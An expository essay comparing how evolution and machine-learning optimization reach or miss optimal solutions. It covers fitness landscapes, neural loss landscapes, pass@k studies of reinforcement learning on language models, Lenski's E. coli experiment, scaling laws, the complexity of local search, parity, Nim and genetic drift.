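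This is good evidence that selection can reach a high peak without crossing a valley, but that peak is not necessarily the highest. Populations that started from the same genotype ended on about 30 different high peaks on average, so chance decided which good version of the gene they got. The starting point also mattered. From 209 of 1,000 random starting genotypes, none of 1,000 simulated populations reached a high peak. Extra generations would rarely help these populations, because once on a low peak they would have to cross a valley to leave it.

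The experiment covers nine letters of one gene in one environment, and a gene with stronger interactions between its parts could behave differently. Papkou and colleagues also could not reliably detect fitness differences below 5%, although much smaller differences determine which strain prevails in nature. When they treated such differences as neutral, populations still reached the high peaks, but by longer routes.

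Pahujani and Krug describe a study that found the opposite. It measured the effects of the 15 mutations that separate part of the Omicron variant's spike protein from the original coronavirus. None of the more than a trillion possible orders of these mutations strengthens the protein's binding to human cells at every step. The researchers concluded that binding was the wrong measure of fitness, since Omicron probably spread by evading immunity. A mutation that lowers one measure of fitness may therefore raise the one that selection acts on.

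### Why a rugged landscape can be easy to climb

Diminishing returns are one reason a population can reach a peak even when there are many others. Suppose that any mutation helps less, or harms more, the more mutations a genome already has. At a peak, removing any one mutation lowers fitness, so each mutation helps when added last and must help at least as much when added earlier. A population that has some of the peak's mutations and no others can therefore add the rest in any order and improve at every step. Experiments have often found diminishing returns, including in folA, though rarely without exceptions.

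Conversely, a landscape with little ruggedness can be hard to cross. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of the NK model with a small, fixed K and a very long genome, where uphill paths between distant genotypes almost never exist because a few pairs of loci block the way regardless of the rest of the genome. A completely random landscape has many more peaks, but uphill paths usually lead from distant low genotypes to the highest ones.

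Counting peaks is therefore a poor way to judge whether evolution will get stuck. Counting the genotypes with an uphill path to a peak is not much better, because a population may take a different path. In long random DNA sequences, the average peak can be reached by uphill paths from about 53% of all genotypes, so a high percentage is not by itself evidence that a landscape is favourable. The folA figures of 76.5% and 73.1% are more informative because they come from simulated outcomes.

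Srivastava and colleagues propose to measure outcomes directly, by

R = 1 − Σ P(peak) × F(peak) / F(best),

where P is the probability that a population ends on a given peak. If it reaches the best peak 70% of the time and otherwise ends on one with 60% of the best fitness, R is 0.12. This is the average shortfall from the optimum, which is what a claim of near-optimality is about. Even an uphill path may be too long to finish, however, since theorists have constructed landscapes where reaching any peak takes exponentially many steps.

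### Loss landscapes of neural networks

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss. It can get stuck at a local minimum, a parameter setting from which every small step raises the loss. In the early 2010s, many researchers worried that training would end in local minima where the loss was still high.

Local minima are rare in high dimensions. At a flat point, the loss may curve up or down in each direction, and the point is a local minimum only if the loss curves up in all of them. If a separate coin toss decided each of d directions, this would happen with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is about one in a million for 20 directions. Large networks have billions of directions, so almost every flat point would be a saddle point, where at least one direction leads down. The random variation between batches tends to push SGD off a saddle point, and it then continues downhill.

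This is Fisher's argument again, and it has the same weakness, because rare traps can still be numerous. Their depth matters more than their number. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues drew on results from physics about random functions of many variables. In such functions, flat points with a high loss nearly always have many downward directions, and local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues found a similar pattern in small image-recognition networks.

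Very wide networks have a further advantage. Let r be the list of a network's errors on its training examples, and J the table of slopes of its answers with respect to every parameter. If the loss is L = ½|r|², small steps downhill change the errors at the rate

dr/dt = −JJᵀr, so that L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2λt) as long as λ does not shrink,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. If λ stays above zero, the loss falls exponentially towards zero and there is nowhere to get stuck. For λ to be positive, the network needs at least as many parameters as the examples impose conditions. The wider the network, the less each parameter has to move, so J and λ hardly change during training. Simon Du and colleagues, among others, turned this reasoning into proofs around 2019 that gradient descent brings sufficiently wide networks to zero training loss.

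These proofs require networks far wider than those ordinarily used, and in real networks J changes considerably. Theorists have also found small networks with poor local minima. The usual view today is that such minima are not the main obstacle in training large networks, but this view rests more on experience than on proof. Large language models are also a different case, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their training loss levels off well above zero, and we do not know exactly how much lower it could go.

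When training loss gets close to zero, we can be unusually sure that it is near-optimal. Squared error cannot be negative, so a network with a squared-error loss of 0.001 on its training examples is within 0.001 of the best any network could do on them. The network may still do badly on other examples, so its performance there needs separate evidence. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard collection of images with random ones. Their networks learned the random labels without a single error but did no better than chance on new images.

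### What a policy never tries

RL cannot reinforce a solution that the agent never tries. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this happens in a common method for language models. The program samples a group of answers to a question and gives each a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. It then reinforces each answer in proportion to

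(rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a small constant. If every answer is wrong, all these values are zero, and the reward provides nothing to learn from. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and the program samples eight answers at a time. It would have to return to the problem about 12,500 times before the first success. Practice on easier problems can shorten the wait if the skill carries over.

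*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether RL teaches language models anything they could not already do. It compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On a test with two problems, for example, a model might solve the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2% before training, then solve the first in 90% and the second never after training. Its pass@1 would rise from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 50%.

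Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read a base model's reasoning for its correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in one benchmark, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems.

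In the same paper, models trained with six RL algorithms had pass@1 scores 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. So training had not come close to the optimum even within a feasible set that contained only problems the base model could sometimes solve.

Several later studies agree. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got right only after RL, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) adds that some of the improvement in pass@1 comes from models learning to finish within the length limit. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model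 completes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong, and finds that such gains are rare.

Other studies found that RL did expand what a model can solve. *KARL* (2026) trained a model on agentic tasks, and the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the matter, because the base models of Yue and colleagues often needed many more to catch up. *Ring-Zero* (2026) is stronger evidence because it used 1,024 attempts. It applied RL to a trillion-parameter model, and pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept improving.

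The starting point and the objective both seem to affect whether RL does more than make a model more reliable. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a partly pretrained model. When the model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, RL only made it more reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective so that it approximates the logarithm of the success rate. An improvement from 1% to 2% then counts as much as one from 50% to 100%, which favours rare solutions. This raised pass@k above the base model's in most of the paper's tests, even for large k. In a closer comparison, however, the trained model solved only three problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one could.

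The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that RL mostly improves reliability where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what that model can do. This makes sense because RL can reinforce a solution that appears only once in a thousand attempts, and doing so can bring slightly harder problems within reach.

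Developers can also supply the missing variants. Yue and colleagues showed that training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised its success rate at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues improved models with much less help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, gave it the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then applied ordinary RL. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

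## How long is long enough

Even if every step towards a better design is an improvement, evolution or training needs time to take them all. Improvement usually slows long before it ends, so a process that has almost stopped improving may be close to the best it can reach or still far from it.

### The long-term experiment with *E. coli*

Lenski's experiment comes close to an ideal test because the environment hardly changes. Twelve populations of *E. coli* have lived in the same medium throughout. Every day the researchers transfer 0.1 ml of each culture to 9.9 ml of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive and compete against another strain. They express fitness w as a ratio of growth rates. If w is 1.7, the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times while the ancestor doubles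 once.

In 2013 Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations:

hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbola levels off at 1.7007. The power law has no upper limit, but fitness rises ever more slowly, by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. Fitness would reach w = 2 after about 290,000 generations, or 120 years.

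Both curves fit the first 50,000 generations well, though the power law fits better. Their predictions for later generations differ more. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested those predictions in more than 1,100 new competitions, using nine of the populations because the other three had changed in ways that ruled out the standard test.

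| | Fitness at 40,000 generations | Fitness at 60,000 generations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 1.631 | 1.653 | 1.3% |
| Power law | 1.660 | 1.725 | 3.9% |
| Measured (average of nine populations) | | | 5.1% |

Under the hyperbolic model, the populations at 40,000 generations were within 4.3% of their maximum possible fitness, but they gained more than that in the next 20,000 generations. Someone who trusted the flattening curve would have wrongly called them near-optimal.

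These gains are unlikely to reflect a rock-paper-scissors cycle like the one in yeast. The researchers measured all the populations against the same reference strains, and an earlier study of 21 samples from one population found no sign of such cycles.

The experiment doesn't rule out a peak. A curve with a higher limit might fit as well as the power law, and bacteria cannot grow infinitely fast. But there is room for much more improvement. Even if the power law continued for millions of generations, the bacteria would grow no faster than some species already do under the best conditions. After 50,000 generations the populations were evidently not at a peak, unless they kept leaving peaks by crossing small valleys.

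One population, called Ara+1, had the lowest fitness, so given diminishing returns it should have gained more than the others, but it gained the least. Lenski and colleagues suspect that its early mutations led it into a part of the fitness landscape with fewer opportunities to improve. The populations therefore reached different levels of fitness after the same time under the same conditions.

Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, checked whether such results depend on how one defines fitness. Lenski's group divides the evolved strain's growth by the ancestor's, but one can also subtract the ancestor's growth from the evolved strain's. If the ancestor doubles 4 times in a day and the evolved strain 6.8 times, the ratio is 1.7 and the difference is 2.8. If the ancestor doubles 5 times and the evolved strain 8 times, the ratio falls to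 1.6 but the difference rises to 3.

In a simulation by Fink and Manhart, the difference levelled off while the ratio kept rising, because the evolved bacteria used more food per cell and left less for the ancestor. Endless improvement could therefore be partly a product of the measure chosen. But when they recalculated the real competitions against the ancestor, both measures gave the same long-term trend, although they ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point. The finding of continued improvement therefore holds under either measure, but claims about which population has improved most are less secure.

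### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model also falls along a flattening curve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from a published graph and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

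where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The loss L is in nats. At 2 nats, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. The first term is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text.

Hoffmann's group used its results to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.974, of which 0.082 is due to its limited size and 0.075 to its limited training text. Training on more text reduces only the 0.075. If Chinchilla were trained forever, it would be optimal among networks of its size and design, but its loss would still be 0.082 above the floor.

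If such a gap shrinks as t^(−a), it halves each time t grows by a factor of 2^(1/a). For a = 0.1, that factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

| Gap shrinks as | Increase in t needed to halve it |
|---|---|
| t^(−0.5) | 4 times |
| t^(−0.3658) | 6.7 times |
| t^(−0.15) | 100 times |
| t^(−0.1) | 1,000 times |
| t^(−0.05) | 1 million times |

If a process with an exponent of 0.1 has run for a year, halving the remaining gap would take about a thousand years, and halving it again would take about a million. In very wide networks, the gap decays exponentially, so each halving takes the same time.

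An engineer can use the same arithmetic to interpret a flat curve. If the last doubling of training lowered the loss by d, the remaining gap is d/(2^a − 1). If d is 0.01, the gap is about 0.035 when a is 0.3658, but 0.14 when a is 0.1. The engineer cannot work out the gap from the last improvement alone.

The exponent a is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on where the floor is. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor changes the exponent for the Pythia models by nearly a factor of two. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent for compute (the total amount of calculation) is 0.067 without a floor and 0.12 with one, and the fit with a floor is much closer.

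There is good evidence that a floor exists. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to small Pythia models and used them to predict larger ones. The curve without a floor gave a prediction for 12 billion parameters that was 0.5 nats too low. For Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, the curve with a limit made the worse predictions.

We know less about the height of the floor. Hoffmann's group estimated it at 1.69 nats, with Chinchilla 0.23 nats above it. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got a gap of 0.16 nats. They traced part of the disagreement to the original fitting program, which had stopped before it reached the best fit.

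Better fitting would still leave the compute needed to reach a target loss uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for formulas that matched them at least as well as the one the standard method finds. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data, the formulas gave amounts of compute for the same target loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Imperfect fitting explains some of this range, since the standard method's error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But in an artificial example, even two fits within 1% of the optimum differed by a factor of 75.

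OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits known runs well but predicts worse the further one extrapolates. The fitted floor also applies only to one kind of network and one way of training it, so another predictor of text might reach a lower loss.

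### Climbs that are too long to finish

Getting stuck on a low peak is the best-known way for a step-by-step search to fail. Kaznatcheev and Volgering point out in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) that a search can also take exponentially long to reach any peak, even if there is only one. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n². For 300 loci, n² is 90,000, whereas 2ⁿ has 91 digits.

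The class PLS, short for polynomial local search, contains problems for which a computer can do three things quickly:

1. produce a first candidate,
2. calculate any candidate's score,
3. find a better neighbour of a candidate, or report that there is none.

The aim of a problem in the class PLS (polynomial local search) is to find any local optimum. Climbing a fitness landscape is such a problem, since it starts from a genotype and moves through mutations that improve fitness. Each step is quick, but reaching a local optimum may take far too many steps. The hardest problems in the class are PLS-complete, meaning a fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in PLS. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

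In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) proved that finding a peak in the NK model is PLS-complete if each fitness component depends on two or more other loci (K ≥ 2). The proof starts from weighted 2SAT, a problem already known to be PLS-complete. This problem has a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of two switches and awards c points if at least one of them is in its named position. A setting is locally optimal if no single flip would raise the total.

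Kaznatcheev turns this into a fitness landscape with one locus for each switch and one extra locus for each rule. Each extra locus contributes c to fitness if its rule is satisfied, and 1 more if the locus itself is in state 1. Its contribution depends on only two other loci, so K = 2 is enough. Changing an extra locus from 0 to 1 always raises fitness by 1, so they are all in state 1 at any peak. Fitness then equals the number of rules plus the points scored, and the peaks correspond exactly to the locally optimal settings of the switches. A fast way to find peaks would therefore solve 2SAT and every other problem in PLS.

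If the common belief about PLS is right, no evolutionary process can find a peak quickly on all NK landscapes, even with sex, drift and large mutations. Kaznatcheev also showed, without relying on that belief, that some NK landscapes have starting genotypes from which every uphill path of single mutations takes exponentially many steps.

Landscapes with a single peak can also be very slow to climb. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem about linear programming to show this for some landscapes without any reciprocal sign epistasis. In these landscapes, an uphill path of at most n steps leads from every genotype to the peak. But a population that takes a random improving mutation at each step will almost certainly take a path whose length grows faster than any power of n.

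### Few interactions are enough

Even a sparse web of interactions between loci can produce such landscapes. Theorists represent the interactions as a graph, with a point for each locus and a line between any two that interact. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons proved in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (2019) that if the graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, every uphill path has at most n(n + 1)/2 steps. With only slightly more complicated graphs, some paths are exponentially long.

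Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2025), in *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints*, give an example of a fitness landscape with a single peak, in which no locus interacts with more than three others. It consists of n blocks of six loci, joined in a row. The search is greedy, meaning it always takes the mutation with the largest gain. Very large populations behave roughly like this because many mutants compete at once and the fittest tends to win.

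The climb is long because the blocks repeat each other's work. After a few changes in the first block, a different set of states becomes best for the other blocks, and they climb until they reach it. The first block then changes again, which reverses what is best for the others, so they have to climb once more. Each additional block therefore doubles the length of the climb and adds seven steps of its own:

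S(n) = 2S(n − 1) + 7 = 7(2ⁿ − 1).

For 50 blocks, or 300 loci, this comes to 7.9 quadrillion steps. At one step per generation, *E. coli* in Lenski's laboratory would need over three trillion years.

Other routes to the same peak can be short. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) describes a landscape whose graph is a set of triangles that share one locus. With 201 loci, its longest uphill path has about 11 quadrillion steps, while the shortest never has more than 602. The paper also summarizes what theorists know about different types of graph. In the table, n is the number of loci, and pathwidth measures how far a graph is from a simple chain, which has pathwidth 1.

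| Interactions between loci | Longest uphill path | Greedy path | Shortest path from the worst start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n | n | n |
| Tree | n(n + 1)/2 | about n² | n |
| Triangles that share one locus | exponential | not settled | at most 3n − 1 |
| Pathwidth 2 | exponential | exponential | unknown |
| Pathwidth 3 | exponential | exponential | exponential |

The last entry in the table comes from Kaznatcheev and Volgering, whose landscape has a starting genotype from which every uphill path is long. Yet a computer can quickly find the best genotype on all these landscapes if it works through the graph piece by piece and is allowed to take steps that don't improve fitness. An engineer who knew the interactions could therefore find in minutes a genotype that evolution could not reach in the lifetime of the universe.

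### The parallel result for gradient descent

Gradient descent can also take exponentially long. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) studied the problem of finding any point where gradient descent stops because the next step would improve the loss by less than some tolerance. They proved that this problem is among the hardest in a class called CLS (continuous local search), even for functions of only two parameters. They also proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD, where PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions exist by a fixed-point argument. Most experts believe that neither PLS nor PPAD has a fast general method, and if so, CLS has none either.

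The result holds only if the tolerance ε is extremely small. As long as the slope is steeper than ε, a well-chosen step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε². The number of steps before the slope falls below ε is therefore at most proportional to 1/ε², and each extra decimal place of precision multiplies this limit by 100. Optimization can easily reach two decimal places of precision, but not a hundred.

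Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026) showed in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients* that the problem remains as hard even for quadratic functions with small whole-number coefficients. In their construction, the extreme precision is in the solution, whose coordinates need a great many digits.

Some machine learning objectives are hard in the same sense. In contrastive learning, a program places items such as photographs in a space so that each is closer to a similar item than to a dissimilar one. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proved that finding even a local optimum of a widely used contrastive learning loss is CLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in CLS.

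This matters less to an engineer than it may seem, because engineers stop training when the budget runs out or the model is good enough, rather than waiting until the slope is almost exactly zero. So we cannot assume that a network has reached even a local optimum, however long it trained.

### Evolvability and parity

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed another way to ask what evolution can achieve in a reasonable time, in *Evolvability* (2009). In Valiant's model, an organism is a rule r that gives a response, +1 or −1, to each situation x. There is also an ideal rule f, which gives the best response. Performance is the average agreement between the two,

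E[r(x)f(x)],

which is 1 for a perfect organism and 0 for one that guesses. In each generation a limited number of mutants meet a limited number of situations, and selection favours those that perform noticeably better. A type of ideal rule is evolvable if some system of mutations can bring organisms close to any rule of that type within a number of generations that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

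In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that evolution in this model is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. The learner never sees an individual example. It can only propose a rule and learn, to within a small error τ, how well that rule correlates with the ideal one. Evolution can do no more than this because selection acts only on average performance. Feldman proved the converse by designing mutations that carry out any such learning method.

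Parity is the standard example of a rule that is not evolvable. Each of n switches is on or off at random, and the ideal response is +1 if an even number of switches in some hidden group are on, and −1 if an odd number are. An organism that has the right group except for one switch answers wrongly whenever that switch is on, which is half the time. Its performance is therefore 0, the same as for guessing, so selection does not favor organisms that are nearly correct.

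A cleverer rule doesn't help much. For any rule r, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ possible parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of those correlations can be above τ. If τ is 0.001, a query rules out at most a million hidden groups. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ groups, so the learner would need about 10²⁴ queries.

Gradient training has the same difficulty. For a network N(x) with a squared-error loss, the only part of the average slope that depends on the ideal rule is −E[f(x)∇N(x)], up to a constant factor, and this is also a correlation. With 100 switches, the slopes for different hidden groups typically differ by about one part in 10¹⁵, and the randomness of the batches hides this difference.

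Parity is easy to solve with the right method. Each example gives one equation about which switches belong to the group, and a little more than 100 examples are usually enough to identify the group by elimination. Evolution and gradient training fail because they use only averages, but they can succeed if the signal is stronger. Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks find the hidden group when it contains only a few switches. The loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, so here too a flat curve would have misled an observer. Training also becomes easy if the network receives credit for each step of a running count, because each step involves only two values.

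### Learning Nim by self-play

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published the perfect strategy in 1901, and it depends on parity. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one below the other, the player to move loses against correct play if every column contains an even number of ones. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move is losing.

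In *Impartial Games* (2022), Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained networks to play Nim using the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. The networks learned to play with few heaps, but they progressed much more slowly as the number of heaps grew, and hardly at all with seven.

Zhou and Riis explain the contrast between Nim and chess by considering a partly hidden position. The visible part of a chess board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but if one Nim heap is hidden, the others often give no information about who is winning. A network that processes most of a Nim position correctly therefore predicts the winner no better than one that processes none of it correctly.

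Long self-play did not come near optimal play in Nim on the larger boards, even though the optimal strategy is simple and has been known for over a century. The networks in these experiments learned only from wins and losses. A network that is given Bouton's rule, or that can write a short program to apply it, does not have this difficulty.

### Whether real cases are this hard

The results on PLS and CLS concern worst cases, which theorists constructed to be hard. Real landscapes may be much easier, and a population may become very good long before it reaches a peak.

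If the best genotype is R fitter than the starting one, and every step raises fitness by at least δ, the climb has at most R/δ steps. For example, a population that gains 0.7 in steps of at least 0.001 takes at most 700 steps. The greedy climb of 7.9 quadrillion steps fits into the same range only if the average gain is below 10⁻¹⁶, which is far too small for selection to act on. So exponentially long climbs don't realistically explain what holds back a population whose mutations have noticeable effects.

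However, the argument does not show that the population ends up near a peak. It stops when no available mutation gains more than δ, and a thousand mutations that each gain slightly less than 0.001 could still add up to a large improvement.

The time a search needs also depends on how it chooses its steps. In *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024) identify a large family of single-peaked landscapes, called conditionally smooth, where the best state of each locus depends only on loci earlier in some order. A search that picks improving steps at random finds the peak quickly on all of them, while greedy search can take exponentially long. Small populations, in which one random helpful mutation spreads at a time, might therefore do better on such landscapes than large ones.

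The available measurements support the idea that good solutions come early. By the fitted power law, Lenski's bacteria made half of their 60,000-generation gain in the first 4,800 generations. In the folA landscape, most simulated populations reached a high peak within 10,000 generations. But that landscape covers only nine DNA letters, far too few to show whether search time grows polynomially or exponentially with sequence length. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) calculated that on many landscapes the time to find a new function grows exponentially with sequence length, even when selection guides the population over a broad region.

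Kaznatcheev cites the bacteria's continued improvement as a sign that populations do not reach peaks quickly even in a constant environment. This seems right, but exponentially long paths are probably not the reason. By one estimate, as few as 100 helpful point mutations spread through a population in the first 20,000 generations. Wiser and colleagues derived the power law from diminishing returns and competition between helpful mutations in different lineages, both of which would also slow a population on an easy landscape.

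The reply is weaker against parity, because parity is hard for almost every choice of the hidden group, not just in a rare worst case, and the difficulty does not depend on tiny differences in fitness. Its importance depends on how often real tasks resemble it. The success of self-play in chess and Go suggests that many do not, since a partly correct understanding of those games already wins more often. A long history of selection is poor evidence that the result is good when partial solutions give no advantage, as in Nim.

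## Drift, noise and traits too weakly selected to improve

Unlike a partial solution in Nim, many real improvements bring a small advantage, but chance can outweigh it. Some carriers of a better gene die by accident before they breed, and even a parent with many offspring passes a given copy of a gene to only about half of them. These chance events cause random changes in a variant's frequency, which biologists call drift.

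### The chance that a mutation spreads

In a diploid species, each individual carries two copies of every gene, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies of each. A new mutation starts in one of them. Eventually it either disappears or becomes fixed, meaning that all 2N copies carry it.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out how likely fixation is. Let u(p) be the probability that a mutation now at frequency p becomes fixed. A generation later the frequency will be slightly different, but the average of u over the possible new frequencies must still equal u(p). If each copy of the mutation raises fitness by s, its frequency rises by sp(1 − p) per generation on average, and drift adds a variance of p(1 − p)/2N. For small changes this leads to

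u″ = −4Ns u′, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1.

The solution is u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp))/(1 − e^(−4Ns)). A new mutation has p = 1/2N, so its chance of fixation is

u = (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−4Ns)).

As a new mutation's selective advantage, s, approaches zero, its probability of spreading to the whole population approaches 1/(2N), because each of the 2N gene copies has the same chance of being the one that takes over. For a helpful mutation in a large population, the probability is about 2s, so a mutation with a 1% advantage still disappears about 98% of the time.

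The table gives the results for s = 0.0001. The last column is for a position in the genome that has two versions, one better than the other by 0.0001 per copy, with mutation equally common in both directions. In the long run, the population has the better version for a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−4Ns)) of the time.

| Population size | Fixation of the helpful mutation, compared with a neutral one | Fixation of an equally harmful mutation, compared with a neutral one | Time with the better version |
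|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 times | 0.98 times | 51% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 times | 0.8 times | 60% |
| 10,000 | 4.1 times | 0.07 times | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 400 times | practically never | practically 100% |

In a population of 1,000, a position is in its better state about 60% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected without selection. More generations would not raise this figure, because harmful replacements keep undoing the helpful ones. If the genome has 1,000 such positions with independent effects, about 400 are in the worse state at any time, and together they lower fitness by about 8%. In a population of 10,000, the loss is only about 0.4%.

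Real populations usually drift faster than idealized ones of the same size, because they shrink at times and some individuals have far more offspring than others. Biologists therefore replace N with the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift equally fast. The usual estimate for humans is only about 10,000.

A large population offers less protection if selection itself fluctuates. Suppose a variant has an average advantage of 0.1%, but that advantage varies randomly between generations with a standard deviation of 10%. If the variant starts at a frequency of 1%, Kimura's calculation gives it only about a 3% chance of taking over, even in a very large population.

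### Neutral and nearly neutral changes

In 1968 Kimura proposed that most genetic differences within and between species have no effect on fitness. According to the review *Molecular Population Genetics*, he was responding to laboratory evidence of a surprising amount of variation within populations and to signs that the proteins of different species had diverged at a steady rate. He reasoned that if selection were responsible for all this, the differences in survival and reproduction would have to be impossibly large.

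The neutral theory explains the steady rate. If neutral mutations arise at a rate μ per gene copy per generation, a diploid population of N individuals gets 2Nμ of them each generation, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of becoming fixed. The population therefore fixes μ neutral mutations per generation, whatever its size.

Kimura accepted that selection built eyes and wings and that many mutations are harmful. Selection removes most of the harmful ones, so they contribute little to the differences between species. In the 1970s Tomoko Ohta added nearly neutral mutations to the theory, most of them slightly harmful. As *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* explains, their fate depends on the balance between s and drift. The mutation in the table is nearly neutral in a population of 1,000 but not in one of a million. So a biologist can't conclude that a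 DNA letter is better than the alternatives just because a species has had it for ten million years.

### The drift barrier

The geneticist Michael Lynch applied this reasoning to traits that selection refines step by step. As a trait gets better, the next improvement usually adds less fitness. *The Population-genetic Environment* (Lynch 2012) places the limit for mutation rates at the point where a further reduction would raise fitness by less than 1/(2Nₑ). Drift then prevents further progress. According to this drift-barrier hypothesis, traits stop improving before they reach what is physically possible, and they stop further from it in small populations.

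Mutation rates are the main test case, because biologists have measured them in many species. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour variants that make DNA copying more accurate. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues review the theory in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*. Suppose a variant prevents ΔU harmful mutations per genome per generation, each of which would lower fitness by h. In a sexual species, such a mutation would stay with the variant for only about two generations before recombination separated them, so the variant's advantage is about 2hΔU.

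If h is 1% and the variant lowers the harmful mutation rate U by a tenth, its advantage is 0.002U, which exceeds 1/(2Nₑ) only while U is above 250/Nₑ. Selection would therefore stop lowering the rate at 0.025 harmful mutations per generation if Nₑ is 10,000, and at 0.00025 if Nₑ is a million. The rate would settle there only if mutations damage the copying machinery more often than they improve it.

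Mutation rates broadly fit the drift-barrier hypothesis. Lafond and colleagues list rates per DNA letter per generation of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in humans, 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a single-celled alga and 7.6 × 10⁻¹² in the ciliate *Tetrahymena*, so the human rate is about 1,600 times the ciliate's. *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* reports that within every major group of organisms, species with larger effective populations have lower rates. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) found that rates also fall as the amount of coding DNA increases. This makes sense because accurate copying prevents more harm when a genome has more sites where mutations can do damage.

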